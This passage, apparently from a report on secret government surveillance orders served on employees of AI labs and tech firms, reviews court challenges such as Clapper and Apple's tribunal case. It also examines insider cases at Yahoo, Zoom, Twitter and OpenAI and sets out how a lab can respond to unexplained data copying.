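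Companies can also challenge surveillance directives in the secret surveillance court. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under a predecessor of Section 702, and lost on appeal in August 2008. The public version of the decision left out the company's name, which the government declassified only in 2013. Documents released the next year showed that the government had sought to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day. An engineer who received a directive personally could bring the same kind of challenge, but it would be unlikely to alert the lab, because the engineer's name could stay hidden for years, as Yahoo's did.

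### When an employer has only a suspicion

Suppose the lab's logs show that an engineer copied customers' conversations at 3 a.m., and the engineer won't discuss it. The lab suspects a FISA directive and wants a federal court to find out whether there was one.

An employer's challenge would face the precedent of *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Amnesty and a group of lawyers, journalists and other organizations sued over Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to target, and some had begun flying overseas to avoid discussing sensitive matters by phone or email. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they couldn't show the kind of injury needed to bring a case.

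The majority said that an expected injury had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' injury depended on a chain of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get the surveillance court's approval and succeed in collecting the messages. The plaintiffs would also have to be part of the conversations it collected. They couldn't create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only feared. The four dissenters thought the surveillance was likely enough to give the plaintiffs standing.

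The majority also rejected the idea that the government should tell a judge privately whether it was watching the plaintiffs. If it had to, a terrorist could find out whether he was being watched by suing and seeing whether the case continued. The same objection applies to a lab, since its customers or managers might be the people under investigation.

The lab would have a somewhat better case than Amnesty did, because it can use its logs to show that someone copied the data. But it must also show that the government caused the copying. The engineer might have been stealing for a competitor, taking a bribe or running an authorized test that nobody had documented. The majority in *Clapper* pointed out that Section 702 isn't beyond review, because a provider that receives a directive can challenge it. That does little to help the lab if the government has treated its engineer as the provider,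 since the engineer would then be the one who could bring the challenge.

Even a plausible claim may fail. In 2017, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court that it had adequately alleged surveillance of its traffic. In 2021, the same court ended the case because the government could not have defended itself without revealing state secrets.

The lab could instead sue the engineer for taking data without permission. If the engineer had been helping an intelligence agency, section 1885a of title 50 would let the Attorney General get the case dismissed by certifying, among other possible grounds, that the engineer acted under a directive or that the engineer didn't provide the alleged help. If the Attorney General states that disclosure would harm national security, the judge can announce the dismissal but not which ground applied.

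Congress seems to have designed the procedure so that a dismissal confirms nothing. In practice the lab might still learn something from the Attorney General's involvement, because the Attorney General rarely takes an interest in an ordinary dispute between a company and its employee. But if the engineer was acting under a secret order, the lab would have sued someone for obeying the law. Nor could the lab infer much from a "no comment" by the engineer's lawyer, since an honest lawyer defending a thief would give much the same answer.

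### Apple's first case

Apple's dispute with the British government is the best evidence of what a court challenge can reveal. Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple can't read their files. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice in January. The notice reportedly required Apple to be able to read such files anywhere in the world. The Times wrote that Home Office sources had confirmed the story.

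Apple soon stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain. It also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about surveillance. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) recounts that the Home Secretary wanted to keep the claim's existence, its subject and the parties' names secret. On March 5 she asked the tribunal not even to announce that a hearing would take place.

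The two judges called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused, though they did not rule it out in an exceptionally rare future case. The tribunal's website listed the date, the case number and the judges' names, but did not name the parties. Ten media organizations, including the BBC, asked for more openness, as did several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress. The judges held the hearing in private on March 14, because letting outsiders attend would have revealed what the government was asking them to hide.

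On April 7 the judges rejected the request for secrecy. They had to accept the Home Secretary's view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed, and they found that revealing the "bare details" of the case would not harm national security. They gave their detailed reasons only to the parties. The public now knew that Apple was suing over the power to issue notices, but the judges refused to say whether Apple had received one.

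That July, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government and Apple to agree on "assumed facts" for a seven-day hearing in early 2026. The lawyers could then argue in public whether a notice with certain features would be legal, without anyone admitting that one existed. The tribunal had used this method after Edward Snowden leaked details of British and American surveillance in 2013.

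The hearing never took place. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. On October 1 the Financial Times reported that a new notice, issued in September, covered British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially changed it, under American pressure. If so, the government could end a court case about a secret order by replacing the order, leaving the company to start again. Apple brought its second claim in July 2026.

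### Why the tribunal confirmed the notice

The Home Secretary argued that even a bare confirmation would damage national security. She relied on the policy of "neither confirm nor deny", which works only if the government applies it consistently because, as Keenan and Basri explain, if officials denied only false reports, their silence would confirm the true ones. A company's refusal to repeat a canary reveals information in the same way, and the policy is meant to stop the public from drawing such conclusions from the government's silence.

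The policy also has a legal basis in the tribunal's rule 7, which forbids the tribunal to disclose information in a way that harms national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the tribunal has treated the rule as an absolute ban, and that judges normally give great weight to ministers' views of the danger because ministers have more expertise and answer to Parliament. The Home Secretary therefore had a strong position if she could show that the government really had kept quiet.

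On November 19, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) publicly confirmed the notice and ruled that the parties could do so too. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had ever before publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

The judges relied mainly on the government's own conduct. The Times and the Financial Times had cited officials who appeared to confirm the notice. The Home Office said its investigations had found no government source, but it gave no details of them. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the briefings. They inferred this from how government and the press work, since nobody had admitted it.

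The government had also let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, while forbidding it to discuss the matter further with Congress, according to a letter that Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson sent the tribunal shortly before the hearing. This departed from the policy, though the audience was much smaller than a newspaper's. It also shows that the minister can permit disclosure of a notice to one branch of a foreign government while restricting disclosure of the same notice to another.

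Finally, the judges looked for signs of harm. The April 2025 ruling had revealed most of the story, but the Home Secretary had produced no assessment that it caused any damage. KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026) reports that the judges gave her assessment no significant weight, since even the evidence they heard in secret didn't support it. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, and that the difference between strong suspicion and official confirmation was "a distinction without a difference" in this case.

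That last point is debatable. Official confirmation sometimes matters, because an adversary can't be sure that a newspaper is right, and because a rule that leaks end secrecy would reward leakers. The finding about authorized briefings largely answers the second objection, since a government has little basis for objecting to a leak it approved. But it doesn't settle what the tribunal would do if the only source had been a rogue official or a frightened engineer.

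An earlier scandal may have made the judges less trusting. In *Beth* (2025), the High Court dealt with false evidence that MI5, the domestic security service, had given about its use of "neither confirm nor deny". The court held that respect for the government's assessments depends on confidence in how it prepares them, and that the government must tell a court about any arguable departure from the policy. Carmichael and colleagues applied both principles to Apple's case.

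### What stays secret

The tribunal confirmed that the notice exists, but not what it requires. It issued two further judgments the same day, one that the campaign groups can't read and another that neither they nor Apple can read, so even the company that received the notice doesn't know all the reasons for the decision. A lawyer appointed to help the tribunal argued on behalf of whichever parties were excluded from a hearing.

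The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and Stanciuc reports that the judges can hear the first two entirely in public. They concern whether the power can cover interception outside the UK and whether ministers can use it to regulate the security that companies offer customers. The answers would matter to a lab that wanted to encrypt its users' chats so that its own staff couldn't read them.

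The tribunal observed that the government can also withdraw from or settle a case to avoid departing from its policy (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government refused to discuss the notice for almost two years, but after the ruling a spokesperson said openly that it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the authorities.

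### An order that never leaked

Apple's success depended on publicity at almost every step. Without the newspaper stories, Gabbard's post and the briefings, the judges could not have pointed to any departure from the policy. They would normally have had to accept the Home Secretary's assessment, unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. A lab that challenged an unreported notice could still get a decision on whether the notice was lawful, but would probably have to litigate in private.

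Apple also knew about the notice from the beginning. The two rulings gave its customers and the public new information, and employees who had not been told about the notice could learn of it from the news. The rulings did not help any employer that the state had bypassed by going directly to its staff.

Suppose the London engineer receives a key notice with a secrecy requirement and asks the tribunal to review it. Following the April 2025 ruling, the tribunal would probably announce a hearing without giving the engineer's name or the subject. The lab might see a case number and the names of two judges on the tribunal's website, but it would have no reason to connect them with its own servers. An engineer who wants the lab to know would do better to ask a Judicial Commissioner for permission to tell it, because the commissioner can give permission without deciding whether the notice was lawful.

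### Complaining without proof

A British lab that suspects an order has one advantage over an American lab, because it can complain to the tribunal without a copy of the order. Section 65 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets a person complain about conduct that they believe an intelligence service has carried out in relation to them, their property or their communications. A company counts as a person, and its servers are its property. The section also covers key notices.

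The employer does need some basis for its belief. In 2016, after a Privacy International campaign led more than 600 people to ask whether British intelligence had unlawfully obtained their data, the tribunal held that complainants must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk of surveillance. This test, which comes from the European Court of Human Rights, is far easier to meet than the "certainly impending" standard. A lab with valuable model weights and unexplained copying in its logs should meet it.

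The tribunal can then require the agencies to hand over their documents, but section 68 limits what it tells the lab afterward. If the complaint succeeds, the lab learns that the tribunal decided in its favor, with whatever details rule 7 permits. If the complaint fails, the lab learns only that the tribunal made no determination in its favor. It gets that answer whether the agencies approached the engineer lawfully or never approached the engineer at all.

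A complaint is therefore a reasonable way to stop an unlawful order, but it is a poor way to find out whether a lawful one exists. By complaining, the lab also reveals to the agencies that it has noticed something. It normally has a year from the conduct to complain, so it can first check for a more ordinary explanation.

Outsiders can use the tribunal too. Privacy International, Liberty (another British rights group) and two individuals brought a claim over Apple's notice the day before the March 2025 hearing. Their only evidence that the notice existed was press reports. They challenged the whole system of notices as well as its secrecy. Their claim continued after the tribunal dismissed Apple's, so the subject was still before the judges when Apple returned. In September 2026, according to Liberty (2026), they argued that the case should proceed on real rather than assumed facts. Outsiders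 can also discuss the case with journalists, because they have no notice of their own to keep secret. But they need either a leak or a power so broad that they can challenge it without knowing who has received an order.

### Review in Australia

Australia allows many exceptions to the secrecy of notices, but it limits court review of the notices themselves. When Parliament created Part 15 in 2018, it excluded decisions made under it from the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, the usual route for challenging federal officials' decisions. Recipients can still challenge a notice in the High Court under the constitution, or in the Federal Court under the Judiciary Act. Those courts can decide whether an official had the power to give the notice and followed the law, but not whether the notice was a good idea. No published judgment seems to have reviewed one.

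An engineer named as the provider could use this route to ask the court whether an employee can be a provider at all, a question that worried Australian developers. The court can restrict what becomes public. The engineer can usually tell the lab about a notice, so the lab's lawyers could help bring the case.

The Federal Court can also review whether a judge or tribunal member lawfully made an assistance order under the Surveillance Devices Act. The engineer may have to bring that challenge without the lab's knowledge. In China, the engineer has no clear way to get before a judge until officials impose a punishment.

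### Asking the government for records

Freedom of information laws let anyone request government records without standing or a lawyer, but they rarely reveal a current secret order. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies. It does apply to the Home Office, but sections 23 and 24 let officials refuse to say whether they hold information connected with those agencies or with national security. A lab that asked whether anyone had served a notice on its staff would almost certainly get that refusal. The November 2026 ruling might help someone who asks about Apple's notice, but it doesn't help with a notice that nobody has reported.

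American agencies also give answers that neither confirm nor deny that records exist, known as Glomar responses. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the ship. Australia exempts ASIO and ASIS from its freedom of information law entirely.

Records requests work better for orders whose secrecy has ended. EFF sued for records of the FBI's reviews of old NSL gags. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the documents covered about 750 letters and identified more than 120 recipients, including banks, phone companies, universities and large technology firms. Some employees may have learned from the newspaper that their employer had once received an NSL. But the FBI had addressed the letters to the organizations, so the release contained no example of an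 employee hiding an order from the company.

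## How employers have found out without being told

A few companies have discovered that their staff were secretly helping a government. At Yahoo, the security team came across a program that colleagues had installed under a secret order. Zoom learned much of what an employee in China had done only after American prosecutors began asking questions, and Twitter reportedly found out only after the FBI warned it. All three found it easier to establish what someone had done than why. No published case seems to involve an engineer who obeyed a lawful order and hid it from the whole company, though any such case would have stayed unpublished if the secrecy held.

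### Yahoo: the security team suspected hackers

The main account of the Yahoo case is Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016), which relies on two former employees and a third person who knew about the events. They said Yahoo's legal team received a classified directive in 2015 to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, left out the security team and had the email engineers write a program to copy matching messages and store them for remote retrieval.

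The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought that hackers had broken in, a sensible guess because a hidden program that copies customers' mail looks much the same whoever wrote it. Finding the program didn't reveal the directive. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, later learned that Mayer had authorized the program, though Reuters doesn't say how he found out. He resigned and told the team that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages.

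Yahoo called the report "misleading", according to *Yahoo denies surveillance claims amid privacy outcry* (2016), and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Yahoo as saying that the scanning Reuters described "does not exist on our systems". That statement is in the present tense, so it doesn't rule out a program that ran in spring 2015. IAPP also reports that others questioned the article's accuracy because it switched between "scanning" and "searching" emails, and that one former journalist had a different theory of what happened. The details of the program are therefore less certain than the headlines suggested.

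If Reuters' sources are right, an alert security team can find secret work quickly. But the Yahoo program examined the mail of hundreds of millions of accounts, and an engineer who copies one customer's conversations once would leave a much smaller trace. Yahoo's executives also knew the reason for the program and could have told Stamos. If the London engineer acts alone on a key notice, nobody in the lab's management knows the reason for the work.

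### Zoom: the employee who dealt with Chinese officials

Julien Jin (Jin Xinjiang) joined the video-meeting company Zoom in China in 2016. In December 2020, US prosecutors charged Jin with conspiring to disrupt online meetings that commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. They added nine defendants in April 2023, including eight Chinese officials. According to the Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*, all ten were still at large, so no court had tested the allegations.

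Zoom knew that Jin was in contact with Chinese officials, whereas the London engineer's contact with officials would be hidden from the employer. Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) acknowledges that the company appointed Jin as its contact for the Chinese government after China blocked Zoom in September 2019. The company therefore knew that officials were making demands, but its lawyers knew much less about what the demands were.

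The Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, which calls Zoom "Company-1", describes two systems for handling government requests. Other governments had to send written requests, under a policy that could involve the legal department. Chinese officials phoned or met Jin, who handled their requests with "Employee-1", a senior colleague in the United States. Zoom hired a chief legal officer in fall 2018, but the FBI found no evidence that the staff who suppressed users' speech in 2018 and 2019 consulted this officer first.

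Jin's messages give a rare view of how Chinese officials ask for secrecy. In November 2019, Jin wrote that the police didn't think the United States should see a report on how Zoom would satisfy Chinese regulators. The chief executive disagreed and said the chief legal officer and the board would need to review it. Jin then said the English version would leave out a passage describing Zoom's monitoring as "global, not limited to China". In April 2020, Jin complained that reporting Chinese requests to American compliance staff would violate the authorities' confidentiality principles. Officials let Jin check their identification but wouldn't leave a copy. In May, according to Jin, state security officers wanted Zoom to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

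None of the messages quoted in the complaint cites a particular secrecy law. The pressure came mostly from the threat of another block. Jin described these demands to Employee-1 in writing while trying to keep them from the lawyers.

A change in access rules led the company to learn of some of the demands. In spring 2020, the chief legal officer announced that staff in China would lose access to customer data stored in the United States. Employee-1 suggested that Jin go through another colleague to use a computer in the United States, and Jin warned that colleague not to put things in email. But Jin could no longer do everything alone. By late May, Jin was bringing several Chinese requests to the chief legal officer and the new chief compliance officer, though the FBI says Jin misled both officers about where the users were.

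These executives had some evidence they could use to check Jin's claims. On June 3, the chief legal officer asked for proof that Chinese authorities wanted a meeting closed, and pointed out that the account's internet addresses and billing details indicated an American user. Jin replied that the details were probably fake. The next day, fearing another block, the chief legal officer authorized Employee-1 to act against a second meeting without a full check of the host's location.

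Jin's work address, which Zoom didn't publish, then received 14 complaints about the meetings in about 20 minutes. The complaints were in English although the meetings were in Chinese, and many had the same spelling mistakes. The FBI alleges that Jin's co-conspirators had joined the meeting with pictures of terrorist flags and then reported their own pictures. Someone who compared the complaints that day might have noticed the pattern, but Employee-1 closed the meeting.

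Zoom learned more after a US grand jury subpoenaed it in June 2020. Its own investigation concluded that Jin had tried to get around internal access controls and had shared some users' data with Chinese authorities, or directed others to share it. Zoom didn't believe its staff had given the Chinese government data on users outside China, except for fewer than ten of them. By December 2020, about 14 months after Jin became its government contact, Zoom had fired Jin and put other employees on leave. The earliest messages in the complaint date from November 2017.

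MSNBC's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) accused the company of caving to Beijing. The complaint partly supports that criticism, because Employee-1 personally closed accounts and the chief executive received emails about some of the blocking, though Zoom's leaders lacked many of the details.

Prosecutors had Jin's messages and still didn't settle how much choice Jin had. In the Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*, one official warned of the Chinese Communist Party's "coercive power", while another said that Jin "willingly committed crimes". Both could be true of someone whose job was to keep the authorities satisfied. An employer with only access logs would find it even harder to tell how much choice an employee had.

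### Twitter: recruitment, not legal compulsion

Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter by recruiting employees. According to charges the Department of Justice announced in 2019, Saudi officials and an intermediary persuaded two employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, between November 2014 and May 2015 to use their access to Twitter's systems to get users' private data. No secrecy law prevented either employee from reporting the approach to Twitter the day it came.

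Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015, at least six months later, and reportedly only after the FBI had warned the company. According to BuzzFeed News, they accused him of looking up thousands of users without authorization, including their phone numbers and internet addresses. Twitter's records presumably contained those lookups all along, but they were of little use until somebody had a reason to examine them.

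Alzabarah claimed to have looked at the data out of curiosity, according to WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*. Some employees do snoop out of curiosity, and a list of lookups can't rule that out. Twitter took Alzabarah's laptop and imposed administrative leave. SecureWorld reports that Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the next morning and resigned by email on the way. The suspension protected users from further lookups, but the confrontation gave Alzabarah a night to leave the country.

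### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

The most recent public case at an AI lab began around September 30, 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations. His trial is set for January 20, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

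The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and to identify an employee. In the statement, quoted in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the company also says it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

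Two months later, the government still hadn't said whether Alfozan acted alone or for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Prosecutors pointed out that a member of the Saudi military had rebooked a flight for Alfozan's wife and son. The defense replied that this person was a relative by marriage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). In late November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a motion in which the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation wasn't necessarily finished.

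Nothing public suggests that any state legally compelled Alfozan. The case is relevant because OpenAI found a device and named a suspect within days, while the FBI, which can question witnesses and obtain travel records, hadn't publicly explained the act by the end of November.

Apart from the Anthropic and OpenAI documents mentioned earlier, labs have published little about how they monitor their own staff. They have some reason to keep the details private, since a thief could use them to avoid detection.

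### One log entry, three explanations

Suppose the lab's monitoring system reports that the London engineer's account copied 300 of one customer's conversations to an outside server on a Sunday evening. The engineer might be stealing them, for money or for a foreign state, or might be obeying a secret order. Or a script the engineer wrote to back up test data might have copied the wrong folder to the wrong server.

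The log shows which account copied which files, when and to where, but that record fits an accident, a theft or a secret order. The choice of files is a weak clue. British, American and Australian orders usually concern a particular customer, while a thief might prefer the model's weights. But recruited insiders can also target particular people, and the users whose data Alzabarah viewed included a prominent Saudi dissident. Signs of concealment, such as a deleted log, make an accident less likely, but they don't distinguish a thief from someone under orders, because an agency may also want the work hidden.

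| Explanation | What the lab might find | What the employee may lawfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or recruitment | Other odd access, links to a competitor, a warning from the authorities | The whole truth, including any bribe or threat; the employee can also decline to answer and ask for a lawyer |
| Compulsion | Usually only the act itself | Depends on the order (see below) |
| Innocent error | A faulty script, a work ticket, a colleague who remembers the task | Everything |

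The lab should check for an error first. It can examine the script and the work tickets without questioning the engineer, so it doesn't risk pressing someone to break a gag order. If it finds an error, it can fix the script. If it finds none, it still can't conclude that a government was involved, because a careful thief may leave no more evidence than an engineer under orders.

An employer can learn more from an outside warning than from a log. An intelligence service may have watched the foreign officials who recruited the employee, which a company can't do. But the British government is unlikely to warn a lab about a British order that it wants to keep secret. A leak can reveal the order itself, as happened with Apple's notice, but an employer can't count on one.

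A compelled engineer can usually take an Australian Part 15 notice or a US national security letter to the lab's lawyers, but needs permission to mention most of the other secret demands described earlier. The safest reply is probably "I'd like legal advice before I answer."

That reply could reveal the order if only people under orders used it. The lab can avoid this by telling all staff that anyone may see an independent lawyer before answering a security question, and that managers will draw no conclusion from their doing so. A thief could use the same reply, but the lab doesn't lose much, since a thief probably wouldn't have confessed anyway.

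The engineer shouldn't invent an innocent explanation, because a false story about a backup script would look like a cover-up if the lab disproved it.

### What the lab can do without knowing the reason

The lab can protect its servers before it knows which explanation is right. It can suspend the engineer's access to customer data and weights that evening, close any open sessions, and hold the interview a day or two later. If it suspects theft, it should talk to the police before it confronts anyone, because an employee who learns of the suspicion may flee, as Alzabarah did.

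Next, it should replace the passwords and keys that the engineer could use, including those for automated accounts, because an engineer who has copied a shared key can still get in after losing their own login. It shouldn't destroy the old keys or the logs. Police who hold encrypted data may lawfully need an old key to read it, and deleting records that investigators might want can be a crime. Storing the old keys offline protects the servers as well as destroying them would.

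Someone else can take over the engineer's work in the meantime. An engineer under a secret order who has moved to a project without customer data can truthfully tell the officer that they no longer have access. The officer then has to find another employee, use a different method or go to the company. The last may be easiest, and the company would then learn of the demand.

The lab should also bring in an outside lawyer, preferably one with a security clearance, who can ask the authorities whether they are concerned about the incident. In San Francisco, reporting it to the FBI makes sense under all three explanations. If the copying was theft, the FBI can investigate. OpenAI's referral led to an arrest within about nine days of the discovery. If the copying was part of a government operation, officials have a reason to tell the general counsel before the lab takes further steps. But they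 might say nothing, so the lab can't treat silence as proof of theft.

Reporting is harder in Shanghai, because a report to the local police could reach the agency that made the request, and a report to the FBI could put the engineer in danger or lead Chinese officials to accuse the engineer of leaking. The lab would do better to cut the access and get Chinese legal advice before reporting anything.

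### Whether locking an account could obstruct an order

In Britain, the United States and Australia, a lab that has received no order and acts for ordinary security reasons probably isn't obstructing anyone. In Britain, the duty to help with a warrant falls on operators that have received a copy. Obstruction offenses generally require an intention to hinder the authorities, and a system that locks any account sending customer data to an unknown server isn't meant to do that. An engineer who can no longer get into the server also has a better defense than one who refuses to help, because courts don't normally punish people for failing to do the impossible, unless they made it impossible themselves.

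The risk is higher if managers have guessed the truth. If they write to one another that the engineer is probably under a FISA directive and that they want to stop it, the same suspension might look like an attempt to defeat the directive. The best evidence of an ordinary motive is a rule that the lab adopted before the incident and applies to every similar alert. If the managers learn of an actual order, they should let the lawyers decide what to do next, and the lab may have to restore the engineer's access or provide the help itself.

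Chinese officials may be less willing to accept this distinction. The counterespionage law punishes intentional obstruction, and the lab might have to convince the agency whose operation it interrupted. Restrictions set before any request are safer. Zoom now limits its China staff's access to its global production network, and its US legal department must approve how requests from any government are handled. A Chinese official who wants data from abroad must then persuade the company rather than one employee, though the employee may still face pressure for failing to deliver it.

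### Staff who obeyed the law

These precautions can punish someone for obeying the law. The London engineer could go to prison for ignoring a key notice, but if they comply, the lab takes away the access their job depends on and colleagues start to wonder why. The engineer can't defend themselves without committing a crime.

The lab can soften this by keeping the engineer on full pay, recording the suspension as a precaution, and setting a date to review it, but an engineer who spends six months away from the production servers may still lose a promotion. Restricting a whole team or office avoids singling anyone out, but it inconveniences many people whom no official has ever approached. Zoom's rule for its staff in China has this drawback.

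A lab shouldn't rely on nationality to judge who might be compelled either, though the Twitter and OpenAI cases may tempt security teams to watch foreign staff most closely. A British key notice could just as easily go to a British engineer with no foreign ties. The risk of compulsion depends mostly on which state can compel the engineer and what the engineer can access on the lab's servers.

Dismissal is the hardest step to justify. Zoom said it fired Jin for violating company policies, including by trying to get around access controls. It could establish those violations without deciding whether Chinese officials had left Jin any choice, but a valid order might require an honest engineer to break the same rule. If the lab knows only that the engineer copied material and kept quiet, it has good reason to keep the engineer's access suspended but not yet to fire them. It would face this choice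 less often if sensitive access always needed approval from several people, since an order to one engineer would then not be enough to gain access.
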